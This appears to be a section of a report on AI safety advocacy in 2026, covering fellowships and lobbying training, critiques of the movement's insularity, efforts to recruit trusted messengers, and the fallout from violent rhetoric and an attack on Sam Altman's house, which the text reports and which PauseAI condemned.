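The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, teaches AI to people who already know politics. Its eight-week *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* had 20 places in the summer of 2026, and earlier fellows included staff of advocacy organizations. Fellows study how AI works and what conservatives should want from AI policy, on issues from competition with China to privacy and jobs. A second program, the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, is due to start in the winter of 2027. Neither program requires a technical background. Neither is specifically for AI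 safety advocates, and some graduates may end up opposing those advocates.

Volunteers get shorter and more practical training. PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* invited them to Washington for four days in April 2026 to learn grassroots lobbying and then meet their own congressional offices. It was the group's first national conference of this kind. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, says local organizers also taught each other methods they had used, such as recruiting at festivals and repeatedly following up with representatives who did not answer.

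These programs can give a specialist some political skills, or a volunteer enough confidence to visit a lawmaker's office. None lasts long enough to substitute for years of experience on a congressional staff. The Horizon Institute's fellows gain experience inside congressional offices, though not as advocates.

### Is the field too insular?

Some critics think the field recruits from too small a part of society, and training more advocates would not satisfy them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, argues that the AI safety community long preferred closed meetings and long technical essays to public persuasion. Many members thought a small group of clever people could solve the problem, and feared that publicity would speed up the race to build advanced AI. The article argues that this secrecy created distrust and left public anger about AI for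 industry lobbyists and populists to exploit.

Its author attended a protest outside Anthropic's offices that March. The crowd was between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The article contrasts the mostly male crowd with a survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. It also cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, who named insularity and overly theoretical arguments among the field's biggest mistakes.

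Alex McCoy, who led the left-wing side of Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety advocates would never match the industry's money and influence unless they allied with organized groups of voters. He thought people would come to protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, and could then be persuaded that a few companies had too much power over everyone's future. McCoy was building such a coalition, so he had a stake in the argument.

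Anton Leicht, who criticized ARI's advertisements, disagrees. He thinks the field's main strengths are respected experts and broad but vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. He also fears that a movement about everything people dislike in AI would drop extinction risk as soon as it had to compromise. One reader of the article agreed that the public should be involved but thought its suggestions leaned too far left to influence a Republican administration.

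The staff lists only partly support the charge of insularity. Only 2 of the 38 people at ARI, the largest group, had worked for an AI safety or EA organization. But its staff include former chiefs of staff and Pentagon officials, who are insiders of another kind. Hiring them helps in Congress but does little to reach the people McCoy has in mind. The lists also don't include race or class, so they can't be used to test the article's complaint about who is missing.

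Groups founded since 2025 have tried to recruit leaders whom particular audiences already trust. Former Tea Party organizers run the Alliance for Secure AI and Humans First, social conservatives lead Alliance for a Better Future, and progressive organizers started Guardrails Alliance. The eight-week Frame Fellowship trains people who make YouTube, TikTok and Instagram videos. Its co-founder Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, told Transformer that people like him needed a voice in any solution meant to benefit them. PauseAI US, an older group, says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states and trains their leaders to hold events and arrange meetings with lawmakers.

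The Center for AI Safety hired an outsider, Baltimore video producer John Sherman, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. In 2026 the Center gave a similar job to a more conventional communicator, former Robinhood and Meta executive Rochelle Nadhiri (*Center for AI Safety Names Former Robinhood and Meta Executive Rochelle Nadhiri*).

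The concern about violent language became more serious on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Transformer's article argues that organized campaigns give angry people a peaceful way to act, noting that decades of climate activism did not produce a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. That comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that blunt warnings about extinction will move a few people to violence.

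Humans First has shifted from safety tests to data centers, which is some evidence for Leicht's other worry, that a popular movement would lose sight of extinction risk.
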